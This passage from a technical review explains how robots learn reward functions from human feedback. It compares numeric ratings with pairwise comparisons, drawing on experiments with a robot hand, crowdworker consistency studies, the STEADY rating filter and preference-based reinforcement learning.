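The last comparison was between learning from ratings and inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations. The arm had to pass through one or two given points, and the demonstrations were imperfect, missing each point by up to 0.1 units. With one point, five ratings led to a score of 995 and five demonstrations to 983. With two points, demonstrations scored higher after five (994 against 970), but ratings had caught up after ten (998 against 996). Every score was at least 970, so both methods nearly solved the task. These results show that ratings can compete with flawed demonstrations on a simple movement, but they are little evidence about harder ones.

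### The real hand

The real hand had no known reward to compare with, so Daniel and colleagues graded its grasps afterwards. A grasp scored −1 if the box stayed on the table or slipped when someone disturbed it slightly, 0 if the hand held the box firmly but changed its orientation, and 1 if it did everything right. The researchers did not use these grades in training, during which the person rated grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000.

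The hand learned a successful grasp in all three runs. The person rated 4% of the grasps in the first run, 8% in the second and 18% in the third.

The third run needed more ratings because the outermost joint of the thumb malfunctioned. The robot had been improving quickly, but after about 80 grasps its performance dropped because it could no longer reproduce the grasps that had earned high ratings. Its new grasps had patterns of force far from any that the person had rated. The uncertainty σ was high for these patterns, so the number of queries jumped. With the new ratings, the robot found another way to hold the box.

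The query rule responded to the broken joint because the fault changed the fingertip forces, although nobody had programmed the system to detect such a fault. A fault that spoiled the grasp without changing those forces would have left σ low and triggered no query.

The hand-written reward that failed to keep the box upright used only the total of the five forces. The learned model takes each finger's force separately, so it can favour the patterns that occur when the box stays upright. The person could see the box's orientation, which the robot could not, so the ratings gave the model information that was hard to put into a formula. But the researchers tried only one simple formula, and a more careful one might have done better.

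Next they tested whether the reward model would work for a different object, a wooden pestle 18 cm long and thicker at one end. They started the reward model with the ratings from the first run and allowed no new queries. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably, so the six ratings of the box were enough for both objects.

This worked because the reward depends on fingertip forces rather than joint positions. The hand had to close differently around the pestle, but a good grip produced similar forces. An egg or a heavy pan would need different forces, so the ratings of the box would be a poor guide. The pestle was about the same size as the box, and the researchers ran this test only once.

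### Asking only if the answer would change the policy

Probability of improvement favors high rewards, but the goal is a good policy. In the simulated reaching task, the program kept requesting ratings after the policy had stopped improving. The 2015 paper therefore introduces another acquisition function, expected policy divergence, which estimates how much a rating would change the next policy update.

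For each candidate outcome o, the program does the following:

1. It updates the policy using the current reward model, which gives a policy π̃.
2. It pretends that the person has rated o one standard deviation above the prediction, refits the reward model and updates the policy again, which gives π\*.
3. It repeats step 2 with a rating one standard deviation below the prediction.
4. It averages KL(π\* ‖ π̃) over the two imagined ratings.

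The program requests a rating for the outcome with the highest average, if that average reaches a threshold κ. It requests no rating if neither a high nor a low one would change the policy much.

On the reaching task, expected policy divergence reached the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer queries, and its queries stopped at around episode 400, when the policy had settled. Daniel and colleagues then removed two restrictions meant to save queries, including the rule of stopping when the best candidate already has a rating. Without them, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many queries, while expected policy divergence needed about the same number as before. Probability of improvement had depended on the restrictions because it has no way to separate outcomes that matter to the current policy from ones the policy no longer produces.

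The other test was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the robot must first swing it the other way to build up momentum. In simulation, expected policy divergence did slightly better than probability of improvement while using less than half the queries. This was an easy test for a reward model, though. The model's only feature measured how far the tip had been from upright, and the programmed rater used that same measure as its reward, so the model only had to learn that the rating equals the feature.

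The researchers then used a real robot and a pole one metre long weighing 10 kg, and a person gave the ratings. They added a second feature, based on the pole's energy. It would be hard to specify how much energy a good swing should have, but a person provides that information indirectly by rating good swings highly. The robot learned the task in all three runs, with an average of about eight queries. In one run, it found a solution with two preparatory swings.

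The new function still has a threshold, κ, that someone must choose. Daniel and colleagues set it to 0.02 for the reaching task, 0.001 for the simulated pendulum and 0.005 for the real one. The low query counts therefore depend partly on tuning, which the counts do not include.

### Someone has to choose the features

The method starts from features that someone has already chosen, and Daniel and colleagues say that finding good ones is beyond the scope of their work. The kernel can have a separate length scale for each feature, so the program can make an unneeded feature nearly irrelevant by giving it a very large length scale. But it can't add a missing feature. Estimating the length scales also takes data. With five of them, plus the prior variance and the noise, the program has seven numbers to set, and the first run on the hand had only six ratings.

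In *Segmented active reward learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Olsthoorn (2017) tried to rely less on prior knowledge. A simulated arm with two joints had to pass through a particular point at a particular moment. Olsthoorn divided each movement into four equal periods and used the average position in each as features, which did not reveal the point or the moment. In one version, the rater scored the whole movement, and a single Gaussian process learned from all eight numbers. In the other, the rater scored each period separately, and each period had its own Gaussian process.

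Rating the parts of a movement separately shows which part was good. But with a programmed rater and 20 runs of each version, it took 40 ratings on average, against 21 for whole movements, and the arm missed the point by 2.3 cm instead of 1.5 cm. Most of the extra ratings came at the start, when each of the four models needed eight ratings of its own. When the arm also had to follow a flat plane at the end, rating the parts reduced the average miss at the point from 4.2 cm to 2.0 cm, but the arm followed the plane less accurately.

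Olsthoorn then did the rating in person and found that the scores for the four periods have to be on the same scale, because the total return is their sum. If the rater scores one goal from 1 to 100 and another from 1 to 5, the algorithm will concentrate on the first. The acquisition function, a version of expected policy divergence, also tended to keep selecting one period for rating while neglecting others that needed more improvement. The neglected periods were always those with low scores.

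More informative features did not solve this, since an extra feature helps little if the person's ratings don't reflect it. When Olsthoorn added a measure of how much the position varied within each period, the arm followed the plane better under the programmed rater but not under the human one. Some movements were flat but at the wrong height, and rewarding them for being flat felt unnatural.

A wider range of objects also makes the reward harder to learn. *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences* (Pinsler, 2017) extended the Darmstadt group's approach to several types of grasp in simulation, using comparisons instead of ratings. With a few known objects, the success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 attempts. With a larger set, the success rate began at about 50%, fell to 25% after 50 attempts and reached only 53% after 500. The robot also had to work out where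 to grasp each object, so the reward model may not have been the main cause of the failure.

### Few runs, and raters who knew the system

Three runs with one box, including one run with a broken thumb, show that the method can work on a real hand, but they are too few to estimate how often it will. They also don't show how much the query rule contributed, because none of the experiments had the person rate the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Five force readings may be so informative that a dozen random ratings would have done nearly as well.

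The human raters were the researchers themselves. They knew what the features measured and how the program would use a score, and they could try to rate consistently. The abstract of *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Human Ratings* (Daniel, 2016), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, says that the teacher will not need to be a roboticist. That may well be true, since judging a grasp requires no programming, but these experiments did not test it. The 2015 paper leaves non-expert raters to future work.

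The choice of raters matters because the model assumes that rating errors are independent, equally large for all grasps and zero on average. A later experiment with 90 crowdworkers makes it possible to check these assumptions. If a rater is less consistent about mediocre grasps than about obvious failures, a single β will be too small for the mediocre grasps and too large for the failures. The program will then give too much weight to ratings of mediocre grasps and request unnecessary ratings of obvious failures.

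Drift is a more serious problem. Suppose a rater becomes stricter during a session and by the end gives every grasp 200 points less than they would have at the start. Because the policy improves during the session, the later grasps are mostly better, and the model will underestimate the improvement. It can't separate the change in the rater from the change in the grasps, because the time of a rating is not one of its inputs. Rating an early grasp again near the end would reveal the shift, but with λ set to 3, the query rule on the real hand never selected the same outcome for a second rating.

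## Ninety crowdworkers rating the same robot twice

The most direct way to measure noise in ratings is to have people unknowingly rate the same thing twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, did this with 90 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The workers watched clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Each clip lasted three seconds and showed one move of 4 or 5 cm left, right, forward, backward or down. The first 100 clips covered six attempts by a partly trained robot, three of which succeeded. The next 100 were the same clips. Nobody told the workers about the repeat, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice it. Half of the workers rated each move as good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10.

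### How consistent the workers were

| | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating both times | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Within one point | – | 58.2% |
| Within two points | – | 77.7% |
| Workers whose ratings changed significantly between sessions | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Average share of the group whose ratings differed significantly from a given worker's | 58.1% | 84.4% |

Raters matched their first answer exactly much less often on the 0-to-10 scale than with two classes, but exact matches are also much harder to achieve on the scale. Random choices between good and bad would match half the time. Random scores from 0 to 10 would match exactly 9% of the time and fall within two points of each other 40% of the time. Compared with chance, 77.7% agreement within two points is therefore at least as good as 76.3% on two classes. Real raters bunch their scores, though, which raises the agreement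 expected by chance.

The 76.3% also implies an error rate of about 14%, assuming every rating had the same independent chance of being the wrong way round.

But not all of the inconsistency was random. For 74 of the 90 workers, either the average rating on the scale changed by more than half a point or the share of moves rated good changed by more than five percentage points. Random errors of the size just estimated would produce a change that large for about a quarter of the workers in the good-or-bad group. They would do so for few of the workers using the scale, yet 41 of those 45 changed that much. The clips were identical, so the workers must have changed how they rated. The significance test in the table found fewer such workers, partly because it compared the two sets of ratings as wholes and did not match each clip with its repeat.

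More workers became generous (48) than strict (26). Yu and colleagues suggest that people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

Neither format was clearly better for learning. The researchers calculated three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from human feedback: the advantage that COACH relies on; a measure of each action's value relative to the others; and the rank of each action from worst to best. Ratings from the two formats did not differ significantly in how well they correlated with any of these (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75). With 45 people in each group, the test could have missed a small difference. The scale also took no more effort, since both groups needed just under half an hour.

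These figures probably understate the noise in harder tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose one that anyone could judge. Some of the inconsistency may have come from workers who clicked without watching, although at least 95% of each worker's past work had been approved. With only one repetition, the study can't distinguish a worker who kept drifting from one who settled on a standard after the first few minutes, and half an hour is too short to show how ratings change over days. The robot also performed identically in both sessions, whereas in real training it improves, which gives people another reason to change their standards.

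### Four sorts of noise

The results are easier to interpret if a rating is written as a sum:

rating = q + b + c + d(t) + ε

Here q is the considered judgment that the reward model should learn. All raters share the bias b, and c is one rater's lasting difference from the others, such as a habit of never giving more than 7. The drift d(t) depends on the time t of the rating, and the random error ε is new for every rating.

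Showing raters the same clips again reveals random error and drift, and comparing raters reveals differences in how they score. Neither method detects a bias that all the raters share, because it is the same in every rating.

Averaging has the same blind spot. If the random error has standard deviation σ and the other terms are zero, the average of n ratings has a mean squared error of

σ²/n + b²

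With σ = 2 and b = 1, the error is 4/n + 1, which is 5 with one rating, 2 with four and 1.25 with sixteen. It never falls below 1. A reward model fitted to these averages would learn the bias as if it were part of the task.

The error also depends on how many people the ratings come from. Suppose that raters' lasting differences have a standard deviation of 1. Sixteen people who rate an attempt once each give an expected error of (4 + 1)/16 + 1, or about 1.31. One person who rates it sixteen times gives 4/16 + 1 + 1 = 2.25, because averaging one person's ratings doesn't reduce that person's lasting difference from other raters. Drift cancels across people only if as many become stricter as become more generous, and this was not the case among the crowdworkers.

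The size of the random error may also depend on the attempt. Daniel and colleagues' reward model for the robot hand assumed it did not. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory as the crowdworker study, 18 people rated the steps of a robot making tea from 0 to 100. When the robot did everything perfectly, the middle half of the ratings for the last step lay within one point of each other. When it had dropped the cup onto the table but still finished the job, the middle half spanned 44 points. Some of this spread may reflect lasting differences between raters rather than random error.

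### Consistent raters can still teach badly

Raters differ in what they value as well as in how they use the numbers. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which the player must find three cards that fit together under certain rules. A wrong answer could be nearly right because it included some of the correct cards or because its cards satisfied most of the rules.

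The researchers fitted a simple formula to each person's scores. Nine people gave significant credit only for correct cards, seven only for satisfied rules, and 20 for both. The formulas explained 84% of the variation in scores on average, so most people applied a fairly steady standard.

The researchers then used each formula to score examples from 10 million simplified boards, and trained one neural network on each set of scores. The best network found the correct cards on all 1,000 new boards. The worst found them on 3.2%, compared with 1.8% for guessing. All 36 people had wanted the robot to learn the same thing, and those who knew more about machine learning did not provide significantly better formulas. The formulas stood in for the people, who might have changed tactics if they had seen the network fail.

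This is a problem for schemes that weight raters by consistency. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which actions they would prefer from a robot in 1,800 pictured situations. They secretly repeated 20 of the situations and gave more weight to people who answered them consistently. Such weights can reduce the influence of careless raters, but they would not have identified the person whose formula was almost useless for training the network. Twenty repeats also measure consistency only roughly. If someone's true rate of self-agreement is 76%, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about ten percentage points.

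### Biases that everyone shares

The tea experiment also produced a clear example of shared bias. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and then went through the remaining motions without it. The 18 raters gave the last step an average of 91 out of 100, not significantly different from the 95 they gave when the robot made the tea perfectly. They were apparently judging how well the robot moved, regardless of whether it was still making progress toward making tea. Adding more raters of the same kind would have made the average more precise without correcting this bias.

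Another 18 people watched the same recordings and estimated how much of the task was complete. They gave the last step 23. Changing the question removed an error that averaging could not, and the new question took no longer to answer.

How researchers show people the robot can also bias their judgments. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people pairs of routes that a wheeled robot took past a standing person, and asked which they preferred. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, on video from above and on video from the standing person's viewpoint. Between any two of these views, people made the same choice only 67% to 69% of the time.

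Much of that disagreement could be random error, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view. But when people changed their minds, they tended to favour straighter routes on video and, in virtual reality, routes that left the standing person more space. Robots trained on the virtual-reality choices kept 1.33 metres away, while those trained on the overhead-video choices kept 1.20 metres away. If everyone rates from the same overhead video, all of their answers will contain this shift.

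Correcting a shared bias requires an outside standard. Eggers and colleagues, who studied people's tendency to praise robots too much, tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into criticism when a person has been praising bad actions. It learned better in a small grid world. However, it identified bad actions by looking up the task's true reward, and people give ratings because that reward isn't available.

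### How well raters agree in newer studies

Several studies from 2026 measured how well people agree about robot behaviour, and simple questions produced the most agreement. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators judged whether a robot had completed its task and agreed on 95.4% of 1,000 episodes. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) asked two people which of two attempts was better, and they agreed on 88% of 200 pairs. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people made the same kind of judgment on two sets of 200 pairs and were unanimous on 78.5% and 80% of them, which corresponds to about 86% agreement between any two of the three.

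Raters made some of the errors because they missed something in the video. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed cases where people's choices conflicted with a detailed scoring of the same videos, and found that people had sometimes overlooked a brief retry or a harmful event. If an event is easy to miss, several raters may miss it, and their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy.

With scores rather than choices, a small panel is usually enough to remove most of the random error. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, had eight people rate 800 videos of simulated robots from 1 to 5. The correlation for a single rater was r = 0.82. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts the reliability of an average of n raters from this:

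rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

It gives 0.90 for two raters, 0.95 for four and 0.97 for eight. A ninth rater would add only 0.003, so the money would be better spent on rating more videos.

*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher figures for real robots. Ten experts scored episodes from 1 to 10 using written criteria, such as smoothness and visible collisions. Reliability was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

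These raters seem far more consistent than the crowdworkers, but they had an easier job. They judged whole episodes, many of them obvious failures, and Liu and colleagues told the experts whether each attempt had succeeded. The crowdworkers judged single moves with only brief instructions. Written criteria probably helped, but none of these studies had the same people rate the same videos with and without the criteria.

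### STEADY: cleaning up one person's ratings

A robot that learns from its owner may have only one rater, so it can't average ratings across people. Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics) for this situation. It assumes that each person uses one range of numbers for moves they like and a lower range for moves they dislike. The filter estimates both ranges from the person's ratings, so a strict rater's 4 can count as praise.

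It works as follows:

1. The program splits the first 20 ratings into a high group and a low group, using their average as the dividing line.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.
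3. It gives the rating a weight according to its position within its group.
4. If the rating is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the program reduces the overlap by moving the lowest rating in the high group to the low group, and the highest in the low group to the high group. It leaves the new rating itself where it is.
5. It passes the weight to the learning algorithm in place of the original number, with a plus sign for the high group and a minus sign for the low group.

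Suppose the high group contains 7, 8 and 9, the low group contains 2, 3 and 4, and the person now gives a 6. Because the groups don't overlap, the distance between them is the difference between their averages. Adding the 6 to the high group gives a distance of 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, and adding it to the low group gives 8 − 3.75 = 4.25. The first distance is larger, so the 6 counts as praise. By the same calculation, a 5 would count as criticism.

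The weight in step 3 depends on two shares of the group's ratings. A is the share between the averages of the two groups, and B is the share between the group's own average and the new rating. If the new rating is on the side of its group's average away from the other group, its weight is 1 + A + B. If it is on the side nearer the other group, its weight is 1 − A + B. Clear praise and clear criticism therefore count for more than doubtful cases. As published, however, the second formula gives a rating more weight the closer it is to the other group. This is the opposite of what one would expect and may be a misprint.

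To test the filter, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's ratings and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They scored the runs with a hand-written reward, which gave 10 points for pressing the button and up to half a point for each move towards it, with similar deductions for moves away. Agents trained on filtered scale ratings scored 4.22 points more on average than agents trained on good-or-bad ratings, and 5.12 more than agents trained on unfiltered scale ratings with 5 subtracted. Without the filter to adjust for how each person used the scale, agents trained on scale ratings did slightly worse than agents trained on good-or-bad ratings.

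The gain over raw ratings is the more convincing result because both sets of agents learned from the same 45 people, whereas the good-or-bad ratings came from a different 45. The researchers already had these ratings when they developed the filter, and they did not test it on new raters or a second task, so it may do less well elsewhere.

STEADY mainly handles lasting differences in how people use the scale. It adapts to drift only slowly, because old ratings stay in the groups and still affect where new ones go. It also always looks for two groups, so even if a robot has become so good that its owner likes every move, it will treat the lower scores as criticism.

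A simpler filter in the same experiment had a worse version of this problem. To keep up with changing standards, it counted ratings above the average of a window of 20 ratings as good and all others as bad. Agents trained this way did worst of all, 6.07 points below those trained with STEADY. This is probably because about half the moves in a long run of good ones will be below the recent average, and the robot learns to avoid them. The short windows that Ji and Chen use avoid this problem because close scores count as ties rather than criticism.

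## Comparing two attempts instead of rating one

STEADY has to infer what each person means by a rating of 4. Comparisons avoid that problem, because the rater only says which of two attempts was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few hundred comparisons can train a simulated robot with a neural network as its reward model.

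### Seven hundred answers and a backflip

The researchers, mostly from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, used eight standard simulations, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and an arm that reaches for a dot. Each already had a written reward function, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure its progress. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. They could also choose "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discarded the "can't tell" answers.

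The contractors had short written criteria. For the hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right or, if the distances were roughly equal, the one in which it was higher.

With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human answers were 50% to 100% as useful as error-free answers from a program, except on the ant task, where people did better than the program. This was apparently because they were instructed to prefer an upright robot, which was a useful hint. However, the human results come from one run per task, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

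The researchers then taught the hopper to do repeated backflips, for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post about the study, says the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The 900 pairs of clips add up to 45 minutes, so people saw about 1% of its experience. Across all the experiments, the paper puts this share at less than 1%, and the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues puts it at about 0.1%.

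The program chose its queries by training three neural networks on the answers and asking about the pairs on which their predictions disagreed most. This disagreement takes little computation to measure and replaces the error estimate that the robot hand's Gaussian process provided. Christiano and colleagues also compared the chosen queries with random ones, which the hand experiments had not done. On some tasks the random queries worked better.

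### From two returns to a probability

The reward model predicts a reward for every time step, but the person only says which clip was better. To connect the two, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each segment, without discounting, and converts the totals R_A and R_B into a probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn the results of paired contests into scores. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If R_A = 3 and R_B = 2, the probability is 0.73. With a difference of 3 it is 0.95, and with no difference it is 0.5.

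Training adjusts the networks to minimise

loss = −Σ [m_A log P(A preferred to B) + m_B log P(B preferred to A)]

The sum runs over all the answers. If the person chose A, m_A is 1 and m_B is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so training changes the model more when the person gives an answer to which the model assigned a low probability.

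A single wrong keypress could change the reward model far too much. If the model predicts a reward difference of 10 between two clips and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer. The predicted probability that the person chooses the worse clip then never falls below 5%, so the loss from the same mistake is only about 3.

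### Fitting scores instead

Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to scores. A program supplied the true total reward of each segment, and the model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the rewards, which makes the numbers hard to fit. For example, predicting 180 for a segment worth 200 gives a squared error of 400, while predicting 5 for a segment worth −5 gives only 100. Training therefore concentrates on the first error, even though it is minor and the second mistakes a bad segment for a good one.

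This result is little evidence about human ratings, because the scores were perfect and the experiment did not test whether people compare more reliably than they rate. Human ratings also have a fixed range, such as 0 to 10, which largely removes the problem of varying size. The researchers also tested Atari games, where they reduced the rewards almost to plus or minus signs, and neither method was consistently better. They report that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they give no measurements of this.

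### Which errors cancel

When one person compares two attempts at the same moment, their drift and their lasting difference from other raters affect both attempts equally and cancel out. A strict rater and a generous one can agree on which grasp was better even if one would rate it 4 and the other 8. This helps when ratings are inconsistent. For example, eight people who rated simulated robots for Kharyal and colleagues often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns.

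A shared bias cancels only if it affects both attempts equally. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. For some pairs, most of them chose the clip with the lower true return, even though the screen displayed both returns, because the better-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect. This was an error only if the written reward captured everything that mattered. De Heuvel and colleagues also used comparisons when they found that people chose different robot routes on video than in virtual reality.

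Asking people to compare two items directly can produce fewer errors than asking them to score each item and comparing the scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested this on seven tasks unrelated to robots, with 100 crowdworkers per task. Some workers gave numbers, such as the share of a box that a circle filled, and others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which was larger. For circles, 17% of these derived comparisons were wrong, against 6% of the direct ones. For the pitch of piano notes, the figures were 29% and 20%. Direct comparisons had lower error in six of the seven tasks, though for counting spelling mistakes the difference was only 42% to 40%. If people compared items by silently scoring both, each direct comparison would contain the random error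 of two scores, as the derived comparisons do. People therefore seem to compare in some other way.

Workers also finished the comparison version sooner, but it showed the items in pairs and may have required fewer answers. White and colleagues found that people gave ratings faster than comparisons in tests with simulated robots.

The drawback of cancellation is that it removes information about the overall level of reward. If the model adds 1 to its reward at every step, both 50-step totals rise by 50 and every predicted probability stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether the reward for an ordinary step is slightly positive or slightly negative. In a task that ends at the goal, that sign determines whether the robot hurries or dawdles, as it did with the excess of praise in Knox and Stone's work. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all their episodes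 the same length, although they did so because an early ending could reveal the goal.

Comparisons alone also can't show when to stop training, since the best grasp so far may still be a bad one.

### How many bits an answer carries

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so OpenAI's post describes the backflip as needing under 1,000 bits of human feedback. For ratings, Daniel and colleagues cited an estimate of 1.6 to 3.9 bits. It comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which collected experiments in which people identified tones, salt solutions, lines and other simple stimuli. The average was 2.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 6.5 levels without error. When people judged a pointer's position between two marks, they conveyed about the same amount, 3.25 bits, whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions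 actually in use.

At face value, these results make one rating worth at least two or three comparisons, but that may not hold for robots. A robot's attempts vary in many ways at once, and nobody in these experiments had to decide how much something like a dropped cup matters. The stimuli were also spread across the whole range, whereas a robot's early attempts nearly all fail. Most of those failures will get the same low rating, which gives the program little information, while a comparison can still identify the less bad of two failures.

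Errors reduce what either kind of answer conveys. If both answers to a comparison are equally likely and a share p of them is wrong, the information is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Each answer conveys 0.67 bits at the 6% error rate for circles. At the 40% error rate for spelling mistakes, it conveys only 0.03 bits, so a person would have to answer more than 30 such questions to convey one bit.

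### A slider between two videos

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people say how much better one attempt was, to get more information from each comparison. The person watches two videos and moves a slider towards the one they prefer. The middle means no preference, and either end means a strong preference.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's speed and the height of its path, and the program has to learn the weights. It assumes that a person places the slider at

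ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (αδ)

Here r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two trajectories, and δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories. The person moves the slider all the way once the difference reaches αδ, so ψ stays between −1 and 1. If δ is 10 and α is 0.7, a difference of 3.5 puts the slider halfway to one end, and any difference of 7 or more puts it at the end. Simply choosing P would rule out only the weights that favour Q, while placing the slider halfway towards P also rules out weights under which P is barely better or much better.

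The slider brings back part of the problem with rating scales, because some people push it to the end sooner than others, so the program estimates α along with the weights. It doesn't need to estimate an offset, because the middle of the slider means the same thing to everyone.

In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a three-way choice that included "about equal". After 20 well-chosen queries, the similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choice, where 1 is a perfect match. The resulting trajectories differed less in reward, earning 100% of the possible reward with the slider and 97% with the choice.

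The researchers then asked 18 people in one experiment and 14 in another to teach a robot to serve a drink, with ten answers for each method. Reward functions learned from the slider predicted further slider answers significantly better than those learned from choices. But people did not rate the robot's final trajectory significantly higher when it was learned from the slider. They also found choosing slightly easier and did not find the slider more expressive.

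Noise probably explains part of this modest gain. In pilot trials, people's slider positions had a random error of about 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1. If the intended positions were spread evenly along the slider, an answer with that much error would carry a little under one bit of information, even though the slider had 21 positions. A plain choice with the same error would carry about half a bit.

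### When theory favours scores

Shah's group also worked out when each method gives the smaller error. Suppose people give n judgments about d items. If they score every item equally often, each item gets n/d scores, and the average squared error per item is

σ_c² d / n

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the error in one score. When they compare every pair equally often and n is large enough, the error also falls in proportion to d/n, but multiplied by a different constant. That constant depends on the noise in each comparison and on how widely the items differ in quality. The better method for 1,000 judgments is therefore also the better method for 10,000, and the choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is.

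The theory does not establish exactly how much less noisy comparisons must be than ratings to be the better choice. In the earlier version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), the upper and lower limits on the comparison error differ by a factor of at least 400,000, which leaves most practical cases undecided. The paper instead recommends measuring the noise of both methods on a few items whose true values are known. In its data, with five workers per estimate, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330), but the two methods were about equal for spelling mistakes.

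The true reward for a robot's task is usually unknown, but researchers can set one by telling people what to value. In *CRED* (2026), people compared trajectories for navigation and tabletop tasks after reading, for instance, that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers could then check the learned rewards against the known reward before running them on physical robots. This tests how well people apply a standard they are given, which may be easier than forming their own.

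The choice of pairs also affects the error. If people compare each attempt only with the next one in a long chain, errors build up, and the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of attempts. If every attempt is compared with one common reference attempt, the total squared error grows with the square. The comparisons that Ji and Chen made within five-second windows are close to a chain. Shah and colleagues' analysis estimates every item separately, so a reward model that generalises between similar attempts should be less affected by this buildup.

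Shah and colleagues assumed that scores are right on average. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, instead assumed that people rank actions correctly on average but distort the distances between them. Their setting is simpler than robot control because each task ends after one action. In one example, an action of true quality r, between 0 and 1, gets an average rating of r². An action of quality 0.1 then gets 0.01, so the differences between poor actions almost disappear. In the worst case, halving the policy's shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings, whereas with undistorted comparisons it takes four times as many comparisons.

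However many ratings it gets, a standard cautious algorithm may never find the best policy if the stored data cover only some of the actions and large rating errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Comparisons do better in this theory because it assumes that they are free of the distortion. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both methods in a problem with two actions, ratings needed fewer answers than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise was at most 4. That limit is very generous, since average ratings lie between 0 and 1 and a variance of 4 allows a typical error twice as large as that whole range. But the comparisons are also very noisy, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a person choosing between actions worth 0 and 1 picks the better one only 73% of the time. Real people may do much better when one attempt succeeds and the other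 fails. Ji and colleagues conclude from the practical success of comparisons that people probably distort them less, which is plausible but remains an inference.

### Six kinds of feedback side by side

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description is a score for a group of similar situations and actions, rather than for one attempt. They tested the models in ten simulated environments, including six walking or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward.

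Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost the least correlation with the true reward, while those trained on ratings or comparisons lost more. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback on one running robot but did no better than average on a walking one.

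These results weaken the case for using comparisons by default, but they leave open whether the same would hold for human raters. The simulated raters didn't drift or have personal ways of using the scale, which are the errors that comparisons remove. Each reward model also had 10,000 pieces of feedback. At the pace of White and colleagues' volunteers, one person would need about 12 hours to give that many ratings. Descriptions would be even harder to collect, because people would need to see a whole group of situations in a form they could judge.

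Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the robot learned. With a simulated humanoid, models with low correlation led to nearly expert performance, while with the ant, high correlation went with mediocre performance. In the slider study, better predictions of people's answers similarly did not lead to trajectories that people clearly preferred.

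## Rating every moment of stored robot video: reward sketching

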